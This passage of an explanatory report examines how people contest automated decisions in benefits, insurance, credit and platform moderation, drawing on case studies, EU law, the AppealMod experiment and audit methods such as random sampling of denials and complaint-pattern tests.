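Few of these systems ended because an appeal process worked as intended. Johnson and colleagues found much the same in a study of 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against. Owners had abandoned 24 of them. In a typical case, someone discovers that the system exists or does harm, and critics gather evidence and publicise it. The owner argues with them and eventually decides whether to repair the system, drop it or carry on.

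Publicity often determined whether owners abandoned a system or addressed criticism of it. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a program to predict child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Owners were less likely to act when they settled a dispute privately. For example, Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, and the company responded only after one user's post about the problem went viral. It then invited the user to a call, so the public didn't learn what it had promised to do.

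Appeals are also usually settled privately, which may be why hundreds of successful Robodebt appeals achieved less than a few weeks of news reports about Child Benefit did.

Courts can force an unwilling owner to stop, but in the cases Johnson and colleagues studied this took much longer, often years. In Arkansas, a program cut people's hours of Medicaid home care. One recipient wrote to ask the state to turn the program off and return to human assessment, and nobody in the state could explain the cut. The state gave up the program three years later, after a court ruled against it. In a similar case in Idaho, the legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to get a settlement. People with a few hundred dollars at stake are unlikely to start such a case on their own.

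Most owners who abandoned a system also left its past decisions in place. Employers didn't look again at rejected CVs, for instance. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others with similar cuts got no compensation. The Idaho settlement was an exception, because it guaranteed the original budgets of people whose benefits the program had cut.

Johnson and colleagues could only study systems that somebody had publicly opposed. The six cases in the table are similarly selective, because in each one at least a few people objected loudly enough for a lawyer, a journalist or an auditor to notice. If everyone had given up, there would probably have been no inquiry, so well-documented failures are likely to understate how much can go wrong unnoticed when people give up.

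## What makes a right to appeal usable?

Most of the people in these cases had a legal right to object, but it failed them at different points. Many Michigan claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The judges who heard the Dutch parents' cases applied the same strict rule as the officials. People with robodebts could win at the tribunal, but the department kept using the method the tribunal had rejected.

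*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) divides such failures into five types by what the person is missing. The third column applies each type to Ines.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | How it could happen to Ines | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The person doesn't know why the decision went against them | Her letter gives only a total | Reasons |
| Explanation without evidence | The person gets a reason but can't check it | The letter says her household's income is too high, but she can't see which incomes the office counted | Access to the data and a way to test the decision |
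| Evidence without a forum | The person can show a mistake but has nowhere to take it | She has a copy of the lodger's Portuguese lease, but the office accepts no appeals | A compulsory appeal procedure |
| Forum without standards | Nobody has said what would make an appeal succeed | Each reviewer decides whether a foreign lease counts | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | The person wins and nothing changes | The reviewer agrees with her, but the allowance stays the same | A duty to correct the decision |

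The steps come in order, so fixing a late one does little for people who fail at an early one. The scheme does not separately cover how long an appeal takes or what happens to the person in the meantime, though both were problems in the earlier cases.

Stewart argues that researchers and regulators have concentrated on opacity and neglected access to evidence. To support this, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People won 101 of the 109 ended cases (93%) in which they got some evidence about how the system worked or had treated them, and 1 of the 11 (9%) in which they got none. Winning meant a judgment, an order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

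Two of the cases show how evidence can matter. An American regulator compared a tutoring company's decisions across many job applicants, found that the company's software was filtering out older people, and obtained a $365,000 settlement. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis could not verify the risk score that a program called COMPAS had given him, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score.

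Stewart warns that the gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Another 17 cases without evidence were still open, and if all of them succeeded, the success rate without evidence would be 64% instead of 9%. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Even with full access to evidence, plaintiffs lost six cases against platforms because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability.

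### The law in late 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the most general right to contest an automated decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex.

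An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each result, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that "a token review" by a human is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The bureau produced a score, and a bank then refused a loan. The court ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have argued that it made no decision, and the bank could have argued that its decision was not solely automated.

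In a case decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not suffice. If the agency considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to put that claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but such explanations often fail to reveal mistakes.

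Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 is a right or a prohibition. If it is a right, it protects only people who know about it and invoke it. A prohibition also protects Marek, who does nothing. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, and according to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, and has not become law. The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which welcomed this. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). A few days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's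 *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). By contrast, UK law has since February 2026 permitted most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health.

The Dutch data protection authority enforced the prohibition in August 2026 by fining Uber 824,990,000 euros. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the investigation began with complaints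 that a human rights organisation submitted for 171 French drivers.

Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The case shows that a small number of complaints can do a lot to expose errors if a regulator investigates the system behind them. It was much less useful as a remedy, because the decisions dated from 2018 to 2022, the drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended, and the fine does not go to them.

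The Digital Services Act sets more detailed duties for online platforms, which must give reasons when they remove or restrict something. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so a program alone cannot reject a complaint. Article 21 lets users go to an independent dispute body, which usually has 90 days to decide. The user pays little or nothing, but the platform does not have to follow the body's decision.

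Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People whom a decision significantly harms can ask the organisation that made it what part a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't entitle them to a new decision. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date for systems that control access to essential services, which matter most to people like Ines. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays Article 86, which is in another chapter but covers only systems on the same high-risk list.

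Since January 2026, a US federal rule has required Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for a treatment, though not for a drug. They must give the reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, while older rules govern the notices that patients get. A doctor given a reason like "no record of six weeks of physiotherapy" would know which document to send. That could prevent some of the denials that insurers now reverse on appeal once the missing paperwork arrives.

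### Explanations that hide the mistake

Automated refusals are commonly explained by saying what would have changed the outcome, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't require the lender to reveal how its model works. But even a true one can leave the applicant unaware of a mistake.

Suppose Lena earns 36,000 euros a year and applies for a loan of 10,000, but a typing error has put her income on file as 30,000. The lender's model approves applicants with her other details if they earn at least 35,000. Her rejection letter reads, "We would have approved your application if your income had been 5,000 euros higher." This describes the model accurately, but Lena adds 5,000 to her real salary, concludes that she needs 41,000, and starts looking for extra work even though she already earns enough to qualify. If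 the letter had included the income the lender used, she would have seen the error at once.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that an organisation revoke a decision. They argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They also note that the person contesting a decision has to find the error, whereas the organisation has to show that its model is reliable in general.

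Designing explanations for recourse can make them even less useful for contesting a decision. Developers often limit these explanations to things applicants can change, such as how much they owe. A past default can't be changed, so the explanation may leave it out. An applicant with a stranger's default on her file might then never learn about the one entry she could have recognised as false.

Now suppose that Lena's file is accurate and any mistake is in the model. The lender requires a repayment probability above 0.8. The model gives her 0.78 for the loan of 10,000 euros, but would have given her 0.81 for a loan of 12,000. Lena objects that a bigger loan can't be easier to repay. If she is right, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two loans, but she can't tell which:

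- If her true probability is 0.85 for the smaller loan and 0.81 for the larger one, the lender should have approved both, and its refusal was wrong.
- If the true figures are 0.78 and 0.74, the refusal was right, and the mistake would have been to approve the larger loan.

The explanation is the same in both cases. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this problem is general, affecting counterfactuals and two other popular methods: LIME, which estimates how each detail pushes a prediction up or down, and Anchors, which looks for details that are enough to determine the result. Combined with sensible intuitions like Lena's, these methods can reveal that the model makes an error for someone similar to her, but not that it made one about her. Lena therefore has weak grounds for demanding the loan. Her objection would still be a useful error signal, because it would give the lender a reason to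 examine its model.

Lena would do better with evidence that does justify a reversal. She can check her own details if the lender shows them to her, and she may know of a fact the lender overlooked. But she needs the lender's cooperation to find out whether equally good models give different results for her.

### Letting people test the program

Stewart, like Huang and Grote, proposes letting people change some of the details of their case to see whether the program would decide differently, instead of giving them one explanation chosen by the organisation. Huang and Grote would limit the number of attempts. Stewart wants people to have this option before they go to court or hire a lawyer, and suggests that in high-risk fields they could use it through licensed representatives. Neither proposal requires the organisation to publish its model.

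Ines could find the cause of the cut in one attempt, by removing the lodger from her household and seeing her old allowance return. Stewart points out that this kind of test works better on programs than on officials, because programs treat identical cases identically and often use exact scores and thresholds.

The test would show Ines how the program behaves, but not that the register was out of date, which she already knows. Someone who doesn't suspect a particular detail may not think to change it, and a tenant who assumes the office is right won't start testing. The tool would mostly help people who already think something is wrong and have time to investigate, the same group that Felstiner and his co-authors expected to benefit most from cheaper courts. For simple programs like the one in Ines's city, a letter listing every income and address would provide much of the same help with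 no effort from the tenant.

People can miss the reason for a decision even when the notice states it clearly. When researchers tried out a new appeal form with people whom moderators had banned from a Reddit community, 11 of the 34 who completed it said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had stated the reason. The researchers changed the form so that the first question asked people to copy out the reason.

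### Reviewers, deadlines and waiting

In an experiment with different appeal designs, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who contest a platform's decision almost always ask for a human to review it, and that many don't know what to write. They recommended forms that tell people what the reviewer will consider, which would help with the fourth type of failure, a forum without standards.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) gives a possible reason why none of the designs in that experiment made the process seem fairer. The situations were hypothetical, and the outcome always went against the participants, whatever they wrote. People might rate an appeal more highly if it could succeed.

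Even an independent human reviewer will repeat the program's mistakes if they look at the same data. Appeals Centre Europe is independent and has published rules and a deadline, but in most of the cases it decided, the platform hadn't sent the disputed material.

Deadlines affect whether people can use a right to appeal. Michigan's claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire that many never saw, while platform users in the EU have at least six months to complain. The organisation also needs a deadline for its reply, because a correct decision can come too late to help. For example, a patient who wins an appeal after a month may have missed the best time for treatment.

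Some rules protect people while they wait for a decision. In Medicaid, people who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their benefits until the case is decided. But if they lose, the state may ask for the money back, and a person on a low income could reasonably decide that the risk is too great. HMRC, by contrast, stopped Child Benefit before making enquiries. Continuing the payments during an enquiry would have spared entitled families most of the harm, though HMRC would also have paid some people who had really left the country.

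### A form that cut the queue by 70%

Making appeals easy also creates work for the people who decide them. On Reddit, volunteers moderate most communities and must let banned users appeal. In 2021, they permanently banned more than 4.9 million users. Atreja and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of them appealed, moderators would have roughly 250,000 appeals to read. A user can send an appeal in seconds, but a moderator may spend a long time looking through that user's history.

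Atreja and colleagues therefore designed AppealMod, a program that asks banned users to fill in a form before a moderator sees their appeal. The form asks what they did and why, how they would behave in future, and which rule they broke. It also shows them five comments and asks which ones the community should allow. The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. They randomly assigned 442 appealing users to the form and let 438 others write to the moderators directly.

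| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Granted, as a share of those seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, and they granted about as many appeals as before. They also replied to 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60%. A moderator said the answers gave useful context that was hard to find on Reddit. Most people who used the form needed less than five minutes.

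Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mostly discouraged people with little chance of success. They trained a model on 6,543 appeals from before the experiment to predict, from the wording of the first message, whether moderators would grant an appeal. People whose appeals the model rated more likely to succeed were more likely to complete the form. Of the 57 people who had sent an abusive first message, only 5 completed it.

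The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial loss. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from half as many successful appeals to about a quarter more. Of the 311 people who gave up, 259 had written nothing abusive. The researchers don't know why these 259 stopped. Some may have been insincere, and Atreja and colleagues suggest that others may have struggled to answer in English.

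Appeal statistics can mislead, as the last row of the table shows. The share of reviewed appeals that succeeded nearly tripled, although the moderators were banning people in the same way in both groups and only the work required to appeal had changed. An overseer who saw only the appeals that reached a moderator could have concluded that the bans had become much less accurate.

### Would friction work for patients?

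A form filters appeals well if people with good cases are more willing to fill it in than people with weak ones. Suppose someone appeals when p × V (their estimated chance of winning times the value of winning) is greater than C (the effort of appealing, valued in euros). If winning is worth 1,000 euros, an appeal is worth 800 euros to a person who puts their chances at 80% and 100 euros to one who puts them at 10%. A form that takes effort that each of them values at 150 euros stops only the second person.

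This goes wrong if the person with the good case underestimates their chances and also puts them at 10%. It also goes wrong if they are having chemotherapy and filling in the form would be as much of a burden to them as losing 900 euros. In both cases, the form deters someone who would probably have won. Both problems are common in health insurance, where most people greatly underestimate the success rate of appeals and those with the most denials are often the sickest.

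The figures also give some reason to doubt that the difficulty of appealing filters out weak cases in Medicare Advantage. If the obstacles had mainly been stopping people with weak cases, the reversal rate would probably have fallen as appeals became more common between 2019 and 2023, but it hardly changed. This isn't conclusive, because the denials themselves may have changed over those years.

On Reddit, moderators could also lift a justified ban because they expected the person to behave better, so many of the successful appeals may have been second chances rather than corrections. The appeal form tested whether people had thought about their behaviour and understood the rules. That was reasonable for deciding whom to forgive, but someone who had broken no rule would have found the form awkward, since they had to say which rule they had broken and what they would do differently. If the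 same questions were used for benefits or insurance, they would push people with a wrongful decision to admit to something they hadn't done.

A form that takes effort can still help people who are right, if the effort goes into providing relevant facts. For example, the city could ask Ines for the date her lodger left and a copy of his new lease. But even that may be too much for some people, as HMRC's 73-question form presumably was for some parents.

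### When a program writes the appeal

AI tools can now do much of the writing for an appeal. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) encourages patients to use AI to challenge insurers that use it to deny care. A chatbot can explain a denial letter, find the relevant part of a policy and write a formal appeal in a few minutes.

If a tool cut the effort of appealing from the equivalent of 300 euros to 150, someone like Marek would appeal even if he were no more optimistic about winning. A tool that also showed him his real chances would help even more. But a tool could not help the neighbour who never saw the letter, and Marek would still have to find proof that the lodger had left and wait for an answer.

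A high success rate among the users of such a tool would be hard to interpret. People who look for help may have better cases or more money at stake than those who don't, and a company that sells the tool has a reason to publish its best results. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of people who were denied a treatment and compare how many in each half got that treatment. The comparison would also count people who were offered the tool but never used it.

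The Reddit form depended on writing taking effort. Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because it is harder to fake regret in writing than by ticking an option. They ran the experiment between April and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. A chatbot can now write a convincing paragraph of regret in seconds, so the same form might no longer discourage insincere appeals. It would still discourage people who don't know about such tools or don't trust them.

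Making appeals easier would uncover more mistakes, but it could also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose AI tools led half of the 100,000 people with an adverse decision from the careless benefits office to appeal, whether or not the decision was right. The office would receive 50,000 appeals instead of 4,000. If it reviewed them all properly, it would reverse 20,000 decisions instead of 2,000, correcting ten times as many mistakes with more than twelve times as much work. The reversal rate would fall from 50% to 40%, even though the original decisions were as bad as before.

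An office could not do this properly without more reviewers. It might take longer to answer, spend less time on each appeal, or let a program reject the ones that look weak. The Digital Services Act rules out the last option for online platforms, and Finland's bill barred its authorities from automating how they handle official appeals. Where no such rule applies, programs could both make the original decision and reject the appeal without anyone having read the file.

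Good writing would also become a weaker sign of a good case. Today, a well-organised appeal may succeed partly because it is easy to follow, which favours people with more education. If every appeal is well written, reviewers will have to rely more on documents, such as a corrected billing code or a doctor's notes. That could be fairer to people who find writing difficult, but it would also favour those whose doctors keep good records and are easy to reach.

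### Review without a request

An organisation can also review decisions without waiting for anyone to ask. Medicare Advantage has an automatic independent review, but only at the second stage. Patients don't have to request that review, but they still have to make the first appeal, so the arrangement doesn't help people who never appeal.

Reviewing every adverse decision would reach all of those people, including the ones who are resigned, ill or unaware of their rights. It would also solve the overseer's problem with missing appeals, because no one would have to guess who had stayed silent or why. If reviewers never made a mistake, the reversal rate would equal the share of adverse decisions that were wrong.

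The obvious objection to reviewing every denial is the time it would take. If each case took 20 minutes, reviewing the Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 that were appealed would take about 160,000 hours, and reviewing all 4.1 million would take nearly 1.4 million. An insurer might reduce the work by denying fewer doubtful requests. It might also rush reviewers until they accept whatever the program suggests, which would be the token review that Europe's data protection authorities warned about.

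Automatic review also lacks the new information that an appeal can bring in, and more staff wouldn't fix that. A reviewer who looks at a request with a missing test result, for example, can't know that the doctor has it. Automatic review is best at catching mistakes that are visible in the file or in another database, such as the payroll records that HMRC used to restore Child Benefit to thousands of people.

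When only the person affected can spot a mistake, the organisation could ask them a question before it decides. The city could write to Ines in March, "We are counting the wages of a lodger at your address. Does he still live there?" and accept a one-word answer by text message. She wouldn't have to know that she has a right to appeal or work out what went wrong. Some tenants would not reply, and the city would have to avoid HMRC's mistake of treating silence as an answer.

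## How can errors be found when nobody complains?

A city can estimate how often its program wrongly cuts tenants' allowances by checking a random sample of the cuts, without waiting for complaints. Checking 200 of April's cuts at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If 10 were wrong, the city could estimate that about 5% of all the cuts that month were wrong, give or take three percentage points. Tenants' willingness to appeal would not affect the estimate, because the city would choose the cases at random.

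### An audit of Medicare Advantage denials

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examines a sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The inspector general drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, then removed cases that didn't belong in the study, such as duplicate bills. This left 247 and 183 cases respectively.

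Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules read every file, and a doctor also read those that depended on whether the patient needed the treatment. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree, but if the doctor thought it was unnecessary, the denial could count as correct without a second opinion. The audit was therefore probably more likely to miss a wrongful denial than to label a correct one wrongful.

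| | Prior authorisation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials in the week (estimate) | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Request met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Met the rules, and the insurer reversed the denial within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The insurers therefore refused prior authorisation that week for an estimated 1,631 requests that met Medicare's rules. Within three months they had reversed about 343 of these refusals, or one in five, mostly because a patient or doctor appealed. In the sample, they reversed every refusal of this kind that anyone had appealed.

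One insurer refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a walker costing about $112 because the patient had received a cane in the previous five years. Medicare has no such rule. Other insurers required an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. The inspector general could not always say whether these refusals were improper, because CMS allows insurers to add their own clinical criteria and had not clearly explained the limits. The 13.3% is best read as the share of refused patients who would probably have got the treatment under traditional Medicare.

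The audit also found a programming fault. An insurer's system had refused a $108 bill because it chose the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the network. The insurer noticed the fault only when the auditors asked for the file. It then said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills.

### Why the audit and the appeals disagree

The corresponding figure looks far worse in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). Insurers reversed 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. But that report used totals of denials and appeals, and nobody read the patients' files to see which denials were right. The office's June 2026 reports also compare denial and reversal rates, including the 95% figure for nursing-facility admissions. The office says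 that figure "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", but nobody can tell from it how many of those denials were wrong.

The main reason for the difference is that the audit covers all refusals, while the reversal rate covers only those that people appealed. The 2019 figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Of every 100 refusals of prior authorisation, about 13.3 were wrong by the auditors' standard, and insurers reversed 2.8 of those. According to KFF's figures, people appealed 7.5 of every 100 that year. If all 2.8 reversals followed an appeal, people appealed about 21% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. Wrong refusals would then make up 37% of appealed refusals, compared with 13% of all refusals.

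Yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in 2019, so something else must explain the rest of the difference. Missing documents may explain some of it, because the auditors judged each refusal only on the records the insurer supplied. Insurers may also reverse refusals to keep cases from reaching the independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that a plan's quality rating suffers if that reviewer overrules it, so reversing a refusal may be the safer choice when few people appeal.

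This calculation is approximate because it combines one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them, and because the 2.8% could be anything from 1.4% to 5.7%. At the top of that range, 76% of appealed refusals would be wrong, so documents or caution would explain little.

### A weekly audit of unemployment claims

The inspector general's audit covered a single week, but states audit unemployment insurance refusals every week through a federal programme called Denied Claims Accuracy. They draw separate random samples of people refused because they had earned too little, because of how they left their job, and for any other reason, such as not being available for work. According to the US Department of Labor, independent state investigators then determine whether each refusal was proper. An appeal doesn't affect whether a case is sampled.

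Between 9% and 19% of refusals in the decade to 2023 were improper, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the American workers' rights organisation NELP based on the programme's data. Causes included state agencies misapplying the law. The department's *Building Resilience* (2025) adds that unclear forms and letters can contribute, because people answer more accurately when they understand the question.

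The results take time to appear. In May 2026, the newest results on the department's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page were for 2024, a reporting year that began with refusals from July 2023. A program that started making mistakes in the meantime could have affected people for many months before the mistakes showed up in the published rate, although a state can look at its own results sooner.

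The programme also excludes claims that the claimant withdrew, so it misses anyone who gave up before the agency decided. Federal rules require nearly every state to run these audits, so Michigan should have been running them while MiDAS was making false fraud findings. But the audits sample refused claims, and many of those findings concerned benefits the agency had already paid. An overseer has to check that the list it samples from includes the decisions it is worried about.

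### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An organisation can review a properly random sample of its decisions and still learn little. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose staff decide disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2019) used this as a natural experiment. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should otherwise have been alike. If reviewers were catching serious mistakes, courts should have sent fewer of the reviewed decisions back to the Board. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, quality review had no appreciable effect on how often courts sent decisions back.

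The most likely explanation is that the reviewers and the courts were looking for different things. A reviewer who checks only whether a colleague's draft is clearly wrong will pass one that a court later sends back because its reasoning is inadequate. An organisation also has little reason to be strict if it publishes the share of drafts that pass as its accuracy rate, because passing a doubtful draft makes it look better.

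Auditors, like the people who review appeals, can make the same mistakes as the program they check. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's auditors use the same rulebook, training and tools as its moderation system, so if the whole organisation misreads a policy, the audit will overstate the system's accuracy.

The inspector general avoided much of this by hiring outside doctors and coding specialists and judging refusals by Medicare's rules. If the auditors had used the insurers' criteria, they would have marked the walker refusal as correct.

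### Looking for patterns in complaints

Audits require access to an organisation's records, which outsiders rarely have. Complaints are easier to collect. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a database in which people report bad experiences with a particular system. They test whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people subject to the system, rather than judging each report.

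Over-representation could mean that the system harms a group more often, or just that its members report more readily. The two are related as follows:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the rate at which the system harms members of the group, divided by the average rate for everyone. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful decision, divided by the average for everyone. Relative reporting is usually unknown, but an overseer may be willing to assume that it is no higher than some limit *b*. If the group's over-representation is at least β, its relative risk must then be at least β ÷ *b*.

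Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as readily as average, and one group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. That group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the system harms its members at least 40% more often than average. In Ines's city, this would apply if tenants with lodgers received 10% of the allowances but sent in 17.5% of the complaints.

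The overseer can repeat the test after each new report. Checking many groups many times would normally produce false alarms, so the test requires stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues capped the chance of ever wrongly declaring a group over-represented at 10%.

They tried the method on 2019 mortgage data from three of the largest US lenders, looking for cases where a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to their income. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated them, assuming in one version that 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances would report and 10% of those in the worst financial position would. With β set at 1.2, their preferred version of the test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average. Lenders had refused financially healthy members of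 the flagged group about 1.7 times as often as average.

The method also worked under the reverse assumption, that only 10% of the healthy applicants reported and 90% of those in the worst position did. The first alarm came after 403 reports and identified a group with a relative risk of 1.65. Stronger over-representation took much longer to establish. With β at 1.8 and the original assumption, the first alarm came after more than 16,000 reports.

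### A group that has stopped reporting

In these simulations, an applicant's decision to report depended on their finances, and applicants of different races with equally healthy finances were equally likely to report. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when one group loses faith in complaining.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and the lender wrongly refuses its members twice as often as average. They have largely given up reporting, so they file only 0.4 times the average number of reports per wrongful refusal. Their over-representation is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so they file 8% of the reports and appear slightly under-represented. The test misses the group that the lender treats worst, even though it works as designed and the assumption about *b* holds (0.4 is well below 1.25).

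When one group stops reporting errors, another can also wrongly appear to be harmed more often than average. Imagine two groups of equal size with equal rates of wrongful refusal. If one stops reporting, all the reports come from the other, so its over-representation is 2. An overseer who still assumed a *b* of 1.25 would conclude that the lender harmed this second group at least 1.6 times as often as average, even though it harmed both equally. The assumption is wrong because the second group now reports at twice the average rate, but the overseer couldn't tell that from the reports.

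The test also can't find an error that affects all groups equally. If a program wrongly refused a fifth of the applicants in every group, and all groups were equally likely to report it, no group would be over-represented in the reports.

Dai and colleagues also used real reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination. Their preferred test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. However, that reporting system depends much less on patients speaking up, because health professionals and vaccine manufacturers have a duty to report. A similar duty for doctors whose patients are refused treatment might help with health insurance, but it would add to the doctors' paperwork.

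### What duplicate reports reveal

A district with few reports of fallen trees may have few fallen trees or residents who don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish these cases by counting repeat reports of the same incident. The first report shows that a tree has fallen, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives indicates how readily residents report problems.

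The estimated reporting rate is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time during which people could have made them. Suppose one district's fallen trees wait a combined 100 days between first report and inspection, and people report them 30 more times in that period. That is 0.3 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree there goes unreported for about 3.3 days on average. In a district with 10 repeat reports over the same combined time, the average delay is 10 days. The first report of each tree doesn't count towards the rate, because without it the tree wouldn't be in the data.

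Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this method to over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to city departments in Chicago. For similar incidents, the reporting rate was three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. In New York, the rate was higher in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. They also proved that without duplicate reports, nobody could tell a low rate of incidents from a low rate of reporting.

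Individual decisions don't usually produce duplicate reports, because many people walk past a fallen tree but only Ines gets the letter about her allowance. A patient and a doctor may both object to the same refusal, but they are far fewer than the people who pass the tree, and they are likely to talk to each other.

A closer equivalent exists when one fault affects many people. Suppose Ines's appeal leads the city to the fault in the register, and it then searches its records and finds 60 tenants with the same wrongful cut. Three of them, including Ines, had appealed. Excluding Ines, because her appeal revealed the fault, 2 of the other 59 had appealed, or about 3%. This figure estimates the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, which can't be calculated from appeal totals alone. It may be too high for other faults, because faults that attract more appeals are more likely to be discovered.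 Still, an organisation that corrects a fault for everyone could easily publish this figure.

Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to compare two lists of known ones. If appeals uncovered 300 wrong decisions and a separate check uncovered 200, with 60 on both lists, the estimated total is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. But it assumes that being on one list doesn't make a decision more likely to be on the other. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for content moderation because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be appealed and to be recognised by an auditor. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

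### What audits and appeals cost and miss

| | Random audit | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work of finding errors | The overseer | The people affected |
| Can estimate how common errors are | Yes, if the reviewers are reliable | No, only a minimum |
| Can find rare faults | Only with a large sample | Yes, if someone affected objects |
| New facts from the person affected | Only if the auditors ask | Often |
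| Who gets a correction | At most the people in the sample, unless someone traces the fault | People who appeal and win |
| Main blind spot | Mistakes that the auditors share | People who stay silent |

A sample of a few hundred cases is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. Suppose one programming fault caused 1 in 1,000 of the 4.1 million denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024. It would affect 4,100 requests, but a random sample of 250 denials would have a 78% chance of containing none of them. If people appealed 5% of the 4,100, insurers would receive about 205 appeals, though someone would still have to notice that they had the same cause.

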